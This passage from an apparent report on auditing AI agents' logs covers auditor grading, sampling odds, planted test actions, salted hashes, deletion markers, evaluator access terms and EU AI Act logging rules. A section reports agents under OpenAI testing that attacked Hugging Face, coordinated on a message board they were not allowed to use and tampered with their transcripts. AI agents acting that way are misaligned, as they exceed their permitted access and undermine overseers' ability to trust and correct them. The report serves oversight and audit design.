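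Evidence from ordinary software gives the second explanation some support. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification. The versions had no code in common, but they failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted Toeda's point in their revision and now describe the 4.6% floor as the most the data allow. Testing panels of three or more auditors on known faults would help distinguish between the explanations.

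### Whether the weakest axis should set the grade

The argument for using the lowest grade is that a dishonest operator needs only one weakness to exploit. An auditor under the operator's control can sign a false opinion, and altered evidence can mislead an honest auditor. An average would hide the weakness. For example, an audit with grades of 3, 3 and 0 would average 2, even though its only evidence was the agent's own account.

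Ghanem and Al-Bander tested this rule against alternatives on all 64 combinations of grades. They put each rule's score and the modelled worst case on the same scale, then counted how often each rule scored an audit too high or too low.

| Rule | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Average of the grades | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Product of the grades | 15.6% | 34.4% |
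| Credit only for 3, 3, 3 | 0% | 35.9% |

The average clearly does badly. The choice between the lowest grade and the product is closer, since the product gives too much credit less often and ranks audits slightly better by their worst case. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade because it is easy to read and shows which axis is weakest. Neither method is suitable for estimating how many faults an audit will find on average.

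Ranking audits by their lowest grade can still put them in the wrong order. The regulator's auditor with provider logs has an overall grade of 1 and a worst case of zero, while the outside firm with the agent's model family has a grade of 0 but a better worst case, 8.9%. Among 1,158 pairs of combinations with different overall grades, the one with the higher grade had the better worst case in 70.5%, the same one in 24.2% and a worse one in 5.4%. The number of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 62 to 134 when the model included a small chance that self-review would report a fault. One reason for the wrong ordering is that the steps on the three axes are not equal. Nobody has shown that moving from 1 to 2 on control is worth as much as the same move on evidence.

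Fixed thresholds have the same problem because a separate minimum for each axis does not let strength on one axis make up for weakness on another. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 fails the provisional high-risk minimum of 2, 2 and 2, but has a better worst case than that minimum (51.6% compared with 45.8%). An audit with grades of 2, 3 and 2 fails the safety-critical minimum of 3, 2 and 3, but scores 77.3%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum.

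The second example reverses once the model includes records fabricated before their first checkpoint, which only evidence grade 3 can expose. Only 12 of the 64 combinations then have a worst case above zero, including the safety-critical minimum but not the audit that had beaten it. The right threshold therefore depends on which faults the auditor has to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander call their minimums placeholders and want every report to publish all three grades. Stating whether the audit could have found each kind of fault would be even more useful.

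### False alarms

All these percentages measure only the share of faults an audit finds. An auditor that flagged every transaction would get a perfect score, but its reports would be useless. The protocol therefore calls for an auditor's false-alarm rate, where anyone has measured it, as well as the smallest fault the auditor can reliably detect.

False alarms are likely to be a practical problem for AI auditors. In Song's experiment, 21% to 35% of the findings in a typical review matched a planted error, depending on the reviewer. Some of the others may have been real defects that nobody had planted, but a person would have had to check them all. A weaker auditor can also mistake good work for bad. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

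### How the six conditions fit the three axes

The three axes cover four of the six conditions for an independent trail. Evidence grade 1 starts from a log that the agent cannot edit, grade 2 requires outside checkpoints, and grade 3 requires proof of origin. The other two axes describe the auditor. The remaining two conditions, sufficient contents and a test of completeness, have no axis of their own, though the protocol separately calls for a statement of scope in each important record.

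An audit of the March emails could therefore get the top grade on all three axes and still fail to settle the claim, because the records had no field for approvals or the fourth email had bypassed the recorder. Even a better auditor would need other records to make up for either problem.

One outside record can sometimes meet several conditions. A statement that comes directly from the bank can largely replace a separate recorder, checkpoints and attestation for the payments it lists, but it cannot replace an approval record.

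## How an outside auditor checks the trail

An independent auditor with witnessed records can still reach a wrong verdict by doing the checks in the wrong order. For example, if the operator has not yet committed to one version of its log when it learns which emails the auditor will examine, it can add the missing entries before the check. The procedure below combines steps from several proposals, mainly Zhao's claim worksheet and Ghanem and Al-Bander's seven-step protocol. No known standard sets out the whole procedure.

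| Step | What the auditor must hold | What the operator could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and its scope | The claim, policy text and decision rule, dated before any records arrive | To name a policy version, a period or the writer of each record |
| 2. Obtain keys and checkpoints from someone else | The recorder's public keys, the witness's key and the stored checkpoints | To use a witness, or to let it answer the auditor |
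| 3. Verify signatures and proofs | The full log for the period, with its proofs | To hand over more than selected entries |
| 4. Obtain counterpart records from their writers | Exports that come straight from the bank, email provider or other service | To authorise those parties to release them |
| 5. Reconcile the records in both directions | Matching rules, clock differences and the originals behind any hashes | To reveal the originals |
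| 6. Plant known test actions | A private list of the tests, with the time and content of each | Permission, or any test without advance notice |
| 7. Report the verdict and what stays undecidable | The right to publish, including a list of refusals | Publication of some or all of the evidence |

An auditor can continue after a refusal but can conclude less. If the operator has no witness, the auditor can still compare the log with a bank statement, and then states in the report that nobody could rule out that the log had been rewritten.

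### Agreeing on the claim

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has settled how to measure that risk. It is much easier to make checkable claims about an agent's emails or payments, but someone still has to write those claims down before an auditor can test them.

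Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before looking at any records, and advises buyers to ask about the records even earlier, before signing a contract. A buyer can use the contract to require the vendor to name the writer of each record and confirm that the buyer's auditor will be able to obtain it, which is much harder to arrange after an incident.

The auditor also needs to know which agents exist. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, the operator supplies an inventory of its agents, their tools and their credentials, and a third party can check it against the identity provider, the store of passwords and keys, and the gateway's configuration. For example, the operator might list one document agent when the identity provider has issued email credentials to two. Without this check, the audit would miss the second agent's emails. Zhao adds a check that the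 agent that ran is the one the operator documented. The model, the tool definitions and the version of the approval step in the run's records should match those officially in force.

### Keys, checkpoints and proofs

An auditor should get the recorder's public key from a source where it was fixed before the audit period began, such as a contract, a transparency log or the witness's files, rather than from the operator. An operator that has rewritten its log could generate a new pair of keys, sign the rewritten records and hand over the matching public key, and every signature would verify. The auditor also needs the old keys, because operators replace them. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft has an event type for key changes, so the auditor can compare each change in the log with the keys that the outside party holds.

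The auditor requests all of the period's checkpoints from the witness and looks for any that are late or missing. Collecting them also fixes the log's contents before the operator learns what the auditor plans to examine.

Ghanem and Al-Bander specify an order for the technical checks. The auditor first compares any hardware attestation report with the published measurement of the software, then confirms that the signing key belongs to that report. The auditor next checks each record the opinion depends on, verifying its signature, the proof that it is in a witnessed log, and the proofs that each version of the log extends the one before. The work grows in proportion to the number of these records.

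Sharif's verification steps include checks that don't involve hashes. Timestamps must never run backwards within a session, the before-or-after labels must follow the draft's rules, and no one-time number may appear twice.

A recorder that crashes halfway through writing can break the chain without any tampering. Sharif requires an agent that resumes after a crash to insert an error record describing the gap. An auditor would want separate evidence of the crash, such as the cloud host's restart log, because someone who deleted records could blame the gap on a crash.

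### Getting records from their writers

A bank or email provider that holds a counterpart record will want the operator's consent before releasing anything, because the operator is usually its customer. The operator can consent in advance, in the same contract that names the witness. The auditor then asks for the records of the whole account over the whole period, and the bank or email provider sends the export directly to the auditor.

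On the first day, an auditor should ask every writer to preserve its records, even if the wording of the claim is still under discussion, because providers delete old records. If an email provider keeps delivery logs for 30 days and the auditor starts work in June, the logs of March deliveries are already gone.

Contracts can also bar disclosure. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will read their documents, and that promise covers the auditor. Hash-only records partly solve this, because the auditor can match approvals to deliveries by the attachment's hash without opening any files. If an email is disputed, the firm reveals only that document, and the auditor checks it against the logged hash.

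The firm can still refuse to reveal the document or claim to have deleted it, and then the auditor cannot answer any question about its contents. Hashes also don't help check compliance with a rule that depends on meaning, such as a ban on sending personal data, because somebody has to read the text.

### How many records to draw

If the records are in a format that software can match, the auditor can compare all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that audit teams have begun to use agents to test whole populations instead of samples. The auditor still has to sample when each comparison takes human effort, such as opening a document or telephoning a recipient.

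Zhao's method leaves sampling aside, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a share p of the actions in the counterpart record has no entry in the agent's log, and the auditor draws n of those actions at random. The chance of finding at least one gap is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If 1% of actions are unlogged and the auditor draws 300 actions at random, the chance that all 300 have a log entry is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap.

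| Share of actions unlogged | Chance of finding a gap with 300 records | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 77.8% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 25.9% | 2,995 |

An auditor who checks a random sample is likely to catch a recorder that regularly drops entries, but unlikely to catch a single deleted email. If the agent sent 10,000 emails and the operator removed one from the log, a random sample of 300 sent emails would have a 3% chance of including it. The auditor would have to sample 9,500 to have a 95% chance.

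A clean sample also supports only the claim that no more than about 1% of emails are missing from the log, not the claim that every email is there. If more were missing, a sample would come back clean less than 5% of the time. Parties who intend to rely on a sample should include the 1% limit when they word the claim in the first step.

The formula depends on several assumptions that an operator could break:

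- **The counterpart record covers the actions.** An email that bypassed both the log and the gateway is in neither, so no sample from the gateway can include it.
- **The auditor draws each record at random from the full list.** An auditor might save effort by choosing ten days in March and drawing 30 emails from each. If a one-day outage caused all the gaps, that sample would include the bad day only about a third of the time.
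- **The operator does not know the selection in advance.** The auditor should draw the sample only after the witness has confirmed a checkpoint that covers the whole period.
- **The auditor recognises a gap on seeing one.** If loose matching rules hide one gap in five, the 95% falls to 91%.

The same arithmetic works for invented entries, with the auditor drawing from the agent's log and looking for each entry in the counterpart record.

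### Planting known actions

An auditor who causes an action knows that it happened and doesn't need a counterpart record to establish it. In the email example, the auditor could use an ordinary client account to request that a price list be sent to an address the auditor controls. When the email arrives, the agent's log, the grant log and the gateway's log should all contain it. The auditor could also request a document that nobody has approved for sending, and the log should then contain the refusal.

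Planted actions can also reveal routes that avoid the recorder, which no sample of the gateway's deliveries would show. The auditor could ask the agent to upload a harmless file to a website that the auditor runs. If the file arrives but the log has no entry for it, the agent has such a route.

The sampling formula applies here too. If a recorder loses 5% of entries at random, 59 planted actions have a 95% chance of exposing the loss. But they reveal very little about selective deletion. A manager who removes embarrassing emails from the log has no reason to touch a test email about prices, so all 59 tests could pass.

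Unannounced tests are hard to arrange. Staff who know the schedule can make sure the recorder works that day, but somebody at the operator has to authorise the tests because testing a live agent can spend real money or send real data outside the firm. One workable arrangement is for a single senior person to approve the limits and a time window, while the auditor deposits a hash of the test list with the witness and reveals the list afterwards. The hash stops the auditor from inventing a failed test later, and the list lets the operator remove the tests from its business figures.

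Ghanem and Al-Bander include a similar step, in which the auditor probes the agent with hostile inputs and test scenarios. They want the auditor to generate the probes with a different model from the agent's, and they want a third party to be able to reproduce a sample of them.

Zhao suggests planting errors to test the audit method. The tester starts with complete records that contain known violations, deletes some fields or whole records, and re-signs a shortened log. The tester then scores the method on correct verdicts, correct findings of "undecidable", false accusations and the time each check took. This test would be worth running before anyone relies on the method, because an auditor who often mistakes a lost record for a violation would do real damage.

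### Reporting what stays undecidable

Suppose the auditor samples 300 email deliveries from March. The log has entries for 297 and none for two. The remaining delivery happened so close to midnight on 31 March that the auditor cannot tell from the clocks which month it belongs to. The two missing entries contradict the claim that every email is in the log. They also suggest, at the usual 95% confidence level, that between 0.1% and 2.4% of all March deliveries are missing from the log. The auditor reports the midnight email as undecidable.

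For each undecidable item, the report should also explain why the record that would have settled it is missing. A storage fault, an expired provider copy, a confidentiality clause and a refusal all leave the same gap, but they call for different responses.

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't settle what happened. If an undecidable verdict carries no penalty for the operator, an operator with something to hide is better off losing a record than keeping it. Treating every gap as a violation would be unfair, since storage does fail. A contract can avoid both problems by making the loss of a required record a separate breach with its own penalty, while the verdict on the email stays undecidable.

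### Access terms in practice

These checks are of little use if the operator can stop the auditor from publishing. AI developers have only recently begun to negotiate publication terms with outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 14 October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR assesses developers' models and safety practices, a broader job than checking an agent's log, but an auditor of a log needs much the same rights.

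A day later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding customer data would seriously limit an audit of an agent's records, because the log of an agent that works for customers consists largely of their data.

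METR's publications from those weeks show how much review terms can differ, even with one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They read only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more non-public evidence. Anthropic could redact that evidence, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted parts.

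OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement.

| Assessment | Access | Company's control over publication | What readers learn about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, at Anthropic | One internal report | Veto and redaction | Anthropic redacted nothing, and no conclusion changed |
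| METR, at Anthropic | Non-public evidence | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Redaction, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Which questions Apollo could not assess, and how redactions affect its conclusions |

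The engagement with the harshest written terms was published in full, while the one with better terms had most of its best evidence left out of the published version. An assessor who sees more confidential information has more that the company will want to remove, and Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Readers of the second assessment have to take part of its reasoning on trust, but they know which part because METR could disclose the omissions and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

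Under its terms, Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An auditor of an agent could apply the same rule when an engineer explains a missing log.

Hashes could reduce how much redactions hinder readers. If the auditor publishes a hash of each record that the operator has redacted, a court that later obtains the records can confirm that they are the ones the auditor relied on.

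### Keeping the evidence safe

An auditor who takes copies away must be able to show that nobody changed them afterwards. The usual method is to hash each file on arrival, note who sent it and when, and work only on a second copy.

The auditor also becomes a target for attackers. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for paid access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it calls both incidents near-misses and has since spent more on security. The safeguards METR (2026) described in February included advice from outside security experts, security tests and audits at least once a year,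 and a system that escalates any alert still unresolved after 12 hours.

The alternative is to leave the evidence on the operator's systems, as when METR's staff work on Anthropic's hardware. This lowers the risk of theft, but only the operator keeps the evidence, so the auditor cannot re-examine a file once access ends. The auditor should at least take away a hash of every file the opinion depends on. If a dispute follows, the operator can produce the files again and the auditor can use the hashes to confirm that they are the same ones.

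### Why a plain hash can give away personal data

The scheme in Sharif's draft logs hashes instead of raw data. Sharif correctly notes that nobody can recover an action's full content by reversing its hash, but hashing offers little protection when the content is easy to guess, because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches.

If someone already knows a payment's payee and other details, they only have to guess the amount, and there are one million possible amounts between £0.01 and £10,000.00. By the draft's figures, writing out a record in standard form takes about 0.1 milliseconds and hashing it about 0.01, so a single computer could try every amount in under two minutes. Someone with the client list could identify a client's email address from its hash even faster. The draft's instruction elsewhere to look for personal data "even in hashed form" is hard to reconcile with its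 assurance about irreversibility.

A salted commitment reduces this risk. For each record, the recorder generates a long random value, called the salt, and hashes it together with the content. It puts the hash in the log and stores the salt and the original content elsewhere. Anyone guessing the amount would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible if the salt is 128 bits long. The operator can prove what the record contained by revealing the content and salt together, or erase the content by destroying both. After erasure, the hash left in the log can't be used to test a guess.

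This works only if each record has its own salt and the salt stays out of the log. A salt stored next to the hash would slow down someone attacking many records at once but would not protect an individual payment.

Salting also makes audits harder. If the authorization server and the mail gateway use different salts, the same attachment has two unrelated hashes, and the auditor cannot match an approval to a delivery without seeing the file. The two systems could share one salt per email, which the authorization server creates with the grant and passes to the gateway. An operator could also destroy a salt to make an awkward record impossible to check, so it is safer for someone else to keep a copy of the salts. Preferably this is not the witness, who would then have both the hashes and the salts needed to test guesses about the contents.

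### Deletion markers that could hide a record

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right in some circumstances to have an organisation erase their personal data. Deleting a record would break a hash chain, so Sharif's draft replaces it with a marker called a tombstone. The tombstone keeps the original record's identifier, time and links, and adds the type of action, the reason for the deletion and its date. It also stores the original record's hash, which the next record contains too, so a verifier can use the stored hash instead of computing it from the deleted contents and continue checking the chain.

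An operator could misuse this to hide a violation. It could replace the record of an unapproved email with a marker that gives an erasure request as the reason. The draft doesn't require evidence that anyone made such a request, or a signature on the marker. The original signature remains, but nobody can check it because the contents it covers no longer exist. The stored hash protects the original record but not the marker's fields, so the operator could also relabel the deleted tool call as something harmless. Every marker has the outcome "success", even if the original record was a refusal.

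The draft is also unclear about what a verifier should do when it finds a marker. Its verification steps require the verifier to flag any mismatched hash as tampering, but its deletion rules allow it to accept the mismatch.

Several additions would make concealment harder:

- The marker keeps every field that is not personal, including the original outcome and the policy decision.
- Someone outside the team that runs the agent signs the marker, which refers to a numbered erasure request.
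- The recorder adds a new entry for the deletion at the end of the log, so that the next outside checkpoint covers it.
- Nobody may delete a record that is under audit or connected with an open incident, unless the law requires it.

The auditor can then compare the markers with the firm's register of erasure requests and look closely at any deletion that soon followed an incident. The auditor can also check the markers against counterpart records. If the gateway still has a record of a delivery at the time of a marker, the missing record probably concerned an email, whatever the marker's label.

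Sharif also suggests keeping a hash of the full content in the marker, to prove later that the content existed. If the hash is unsalted, someone could still recover a guessable payment or address after it is erased. Salting prevents this only if the salt is deleted too, which also destroys the proof. An organisation therefore has to choose between lasting proof and real erasure for each kind of data, and should normally choose erasure for guessable personal data.

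### How long to keep records

Sharif recommends keeping records from systems that the EU classes as high-risk for 12 months, and records from other systems for six. By the draft's estimates, an agent that produces 10,000 records a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes of storage for a year, so storage is not the obstacle.

The argument for deleting records sooner is privacy. Any stored record can leak, and a second writer doubles the number of places it can leak from. The remedy in data protection law is data minimisation, which means keeping no more than the purpose requires. For counterpart records, Zhao proposes that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the March emails, it would keep the sender, recipient, time and attachment hash, but not the message text.

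Organisations often discover problems late, which is a reason to keep records longer. If records are kept for only 30 days and a fault takes 60 days to notice, the records of when it began will already be gone. A sensible retention period is therefore the time the operator usually takes to find a problem, plus enough time for an audit.

Keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time resolves much of the conflict. The operator can keep checkpoints for years because they contain no message text. It can delete full contents after a few months unless an incident or audit suspends the deletion. Individual hashes are worth keeping longer than the contents, though not as long as the checkpoints, because other people often have copies of what the operator deleted. For example, if the recipient of an email still has the attachment, the auditor can check it against the hash in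 the log, provided whoever holds the salts has kept the one for that record.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing shows how an outside investigation works when the record is large, partly unreliable and held by the operator. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the main activity at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected something suspicious on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

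Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour and published METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the single week of the attack on Hugging Face and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the full two months of the episode, so for most of that time outsiders have mainly OpenAI's account.

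Even that one week left more material than three people could read. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. The investigators used AI models to help with the analysis, but these models were similar to the ones in the incident and were often swayed by the agents' reasoning. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous". This is direct evidence for the concern about auditors that share a model family with the agents they examine.

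In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work that led back to one coordinating agent. If the sample was random, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. That is enough to show that coordination was common, but a random sample of 30 can't rule out rarer conduct, because about three times out of four it would miss a behaviour found in 1% of the agents.

The agents wrote their messages for one another rather than for an auditor, which makes the messages good evidence of who asked whom to do what. They are weaker evidence of what happened next, because an agent that reports a success to another agent may be wrong. An auditor could check those claims against Hugging Face's server logs, which could also confirm or correct the figure of 41 affected data-processing workers at Hugging Face given in OpenAI's report. Since some agents tried to tamper with their transcripts,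 copies made at the time and kept out of their reach would be stronger evidence than anything collected in August.

Shivam reports that OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and rebuilt it in early July, before the attack and more than a week before the detection on 19 July. It is still unclear what OpenAI understood at that point. To find out, an auditor would need records from before the week under review, including a copy of the service from before the rebuild.

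## What laws, standards and drafts require

An operator can refuse an auditor something at every step of an audit, and may never have kept the records the auditor needs. Laws and standards could limit that freedom. The EU's AI Act is the main binding example, but its logging rules do not apply yet, cover only some agents, and leave the logs with the companies that build and run those agents.

### What the AI Act requires of logs

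The Act places duties on "providers" and "deployers". A provider is the company that puts a finished AI system on the market under its own name. It may not be the company that supplies the model, so "system provider" is a clearer term. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, usually the operator.

Article 12 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to:

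- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or a change that the original compliance assessment did not foresee
- the system provider's monitoring of the product after it goes on sale
- the operator's monitoring of the system in use

The article names specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For every other system, the Act leaves open what data to log, as the appliedAI Institute notes in its engineering guide. The maker of a hiring agent could log the name of each tool the agent called but not the arguments, and still have an arguable case that the log served all three purposes.

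Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute edition, requires the system provider to keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the operator. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

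The six-month minimum is short for an audit trail. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* imagines a dispute eighteen months after the event. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act, can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement. A company that deletes every log after six months meets the minimum, but an authority could still decide that the system's purpose required a longer period.

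The words "under its control" also leave a gap for agents. If a cloud company runs the harness and holds the session log but is neither the system provider nor the operator, Articles 19 and 26 do not require it to keep anything. Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring the system provider and the suppliers of its models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the system provider needs to comply. The agreement could cover a tool supplier's logs, which would be counterpart records. But the access goes to the system provider, not to an outside auditor, and the duty does not cover free, open-source tools.

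None of these articles expressly requires tamper evidence, a separate recorder or a comparison with anyone else's records.

### New dates and exemptions

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to its recitals, late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

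The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already need safety approval under the laws in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. The wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 did not change, but several of the amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) affect the scope of those articles.

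A high-risk system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could run without the required logging after the deadline. If replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change, the exemption would not last long. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

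Machinery has moved to a list of products to which Article 12 does not directly apply. For other products under Annex I, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing safety law gives at least equal protection, and it can then limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, as the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains. An agent normally counts as an AI system, and the Act's logging rules apply if it is high-risk.

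The classification depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to be used for. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives as examples agents that score credit applications, filter CVs, decide who receives healthcare benefits, price insurance or triage emergency calls. A system in one of these areas may be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, but that would be hard to argue for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results.

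The document agent in the March example is therefore probably not high-risk, and neither is an agent that pays invoices, however large the sums. An agent that ranks job applicants probably is, even if it cannot send anything outside the firm. The high-risk category is a poor guide to which agents need an audit trail, because that need depends on what an agent can do as well as on the field it works in.

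Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed for a broad range of tasks, such as a general-purpose agent, also counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft applies the same approach to linked agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A company could not avoid the rules by having one agent read CVs and another rank them. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

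An operator can become a system provider by changing what an agent is for. If the law firm starts using its document agent to rank job applicants, it takes on the duty to build in logging. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access. Under the amended Article 25, it does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The firm might then have to add logging to software it does not fully understand.

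### What authorities can demand

The AI Office is the only supervisor for many agents built by the company that also developed the model. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office can order such a company to explain its system, give access to it and retain any data needed to check compliance. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and seal them. The Office can also appoint independent outside auditors.

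These powers work well against an operator that withholds its records. If a company refuses, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it continues to refuse. An auditor appointed by the AI Office also does not depend on the company's goodwill for access.

Copying a log preserves its contents only as they stand on the day of the inspection, and a retention order preserves only what the company still has. If the company rewrote the log a month earlier, the officials will receive the rewritten version. The AI Office could ask the company's suppliers or customers for matching records, but the logging articles do not ensure that those records exist.

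The powers are also discretionary. An audit may follow if the AI Office suspects a breach, but the Act does not require regular outside audits of agents' logs. The AI Office's exclusive role covers operators only if they are the system's provider or belong to the provider's group. A firm that buys a hiring agent and runs it itself would answer to a national authority.

### Whether Article 12 implies verifiable logs

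People who build logging tools tend to interpret Article 12 as requiring more than it states. A contributor to the European Commission forum argues that the records matter only when someone outside the company has to rely on them. On this reading, the Act implicitly requires records that outsiders can check, though its wording requires only records.

Help Net Security's article accepts that the Act does not use the term "tamper-proof", but argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. The article and the forum post each come from someone who builds a tool for signing agents' records.

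Article 12 gives some support to this reading. It requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a log that a company can rewrite provides little traceability when that company is under suspicion. A court could reasonably decide that an agent making decisions about people's jobs needs a log that can be trusted even then.

The literal reading is stronger, though. Where the legislators wanted logs to have particular contents, as for biometric identification, they listed them, and they could have listed protection against alteration too. Articles 19 and 26 also leave the logs with the companies whose conduct they record, without requiring a copy elsewhere. A company with a well-kept ordinary log would therefore have a good argument that it complies.

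A log that can be altered still has evidential value, because entries that count against the operator are strong evidence.

The Help Net Security article recommends signing each action with a key the agent does not have, chaining the signatures, and storing the result out of the agent's reach. This would not be enough either, because it protects the log from the agent but not from an operator that holds the key.

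Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 12 means. In the meantime, the Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply it. The July amendment added Article 26 to what they must cover, so the guidelines could address the operator's logs as well as the system's design.

### The two standards on logging

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method meets the requirements.

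The European draft standard on logging is prEN 18229-1, from the standards body CEN. Its public preview, *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN, 2026), describes a standard for companies in any sector that put AI systems on the market. National standards bodies began reviewing the draft on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027 (*prEN 18229-1*, 2026). That would leave companies about six months before the first logging duties start.

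The preview of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, contains the scope, definitions and headings, but not the requirements. The headings cover choosing which events to log, reviewing that choice as the system changes, and storing, retaining and protecting the logs. The contents list also includes a table of traceability levels, so the requirements are probably stricter for some systems than for others.

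A requirement on tamper evidence would most likely appear in the clause on log protection, but that clause is short. In CEN's contents list, the clauses on storage, log protection and the events to log all begin on page 13, and log protection shares its part of that page with privacy and coverage of the system's life cycle. That leaves room for a general duty to protect the log, but hardly any for rules on witnesses, checkpoints and keys.

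ISO/IEC 24970 is the international counterpart. According to the abstract on ISO's website, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) adds that the draft is meant to make logs useful for monitoring and audits while taking account of security, privacy and performance.

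Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. ISO's page lists it as "under publication", which means it is in the final production steps. The European draft cites it as a normative reference, so some or all of its content becomes part of the European requirements. A company preparing for the Act will probably need both documents.

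### Standards for auditors and voluntary drafts

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for auditors rather than logs. It applies to organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies and procedures for developing and using AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which requires them to identify and manage threats to their impartiality. One such threat is that the companies they certify pay them.

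A certificate of this kind is evidence that a company has suitable procedures and that a reasonably independent body examined them. It does not show that a particular agent's log for a given month is complete. A certifier could confirm that the company has a policy of reviewing its gateway logs every month and still not check any emails against those logs itself.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues on agents' authentication, which an IETF working group has taken up, goes further on records. It describes an agent identity management system (AIMS) and requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven items:

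- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorisation decision
- the time and an identifier linking related requests
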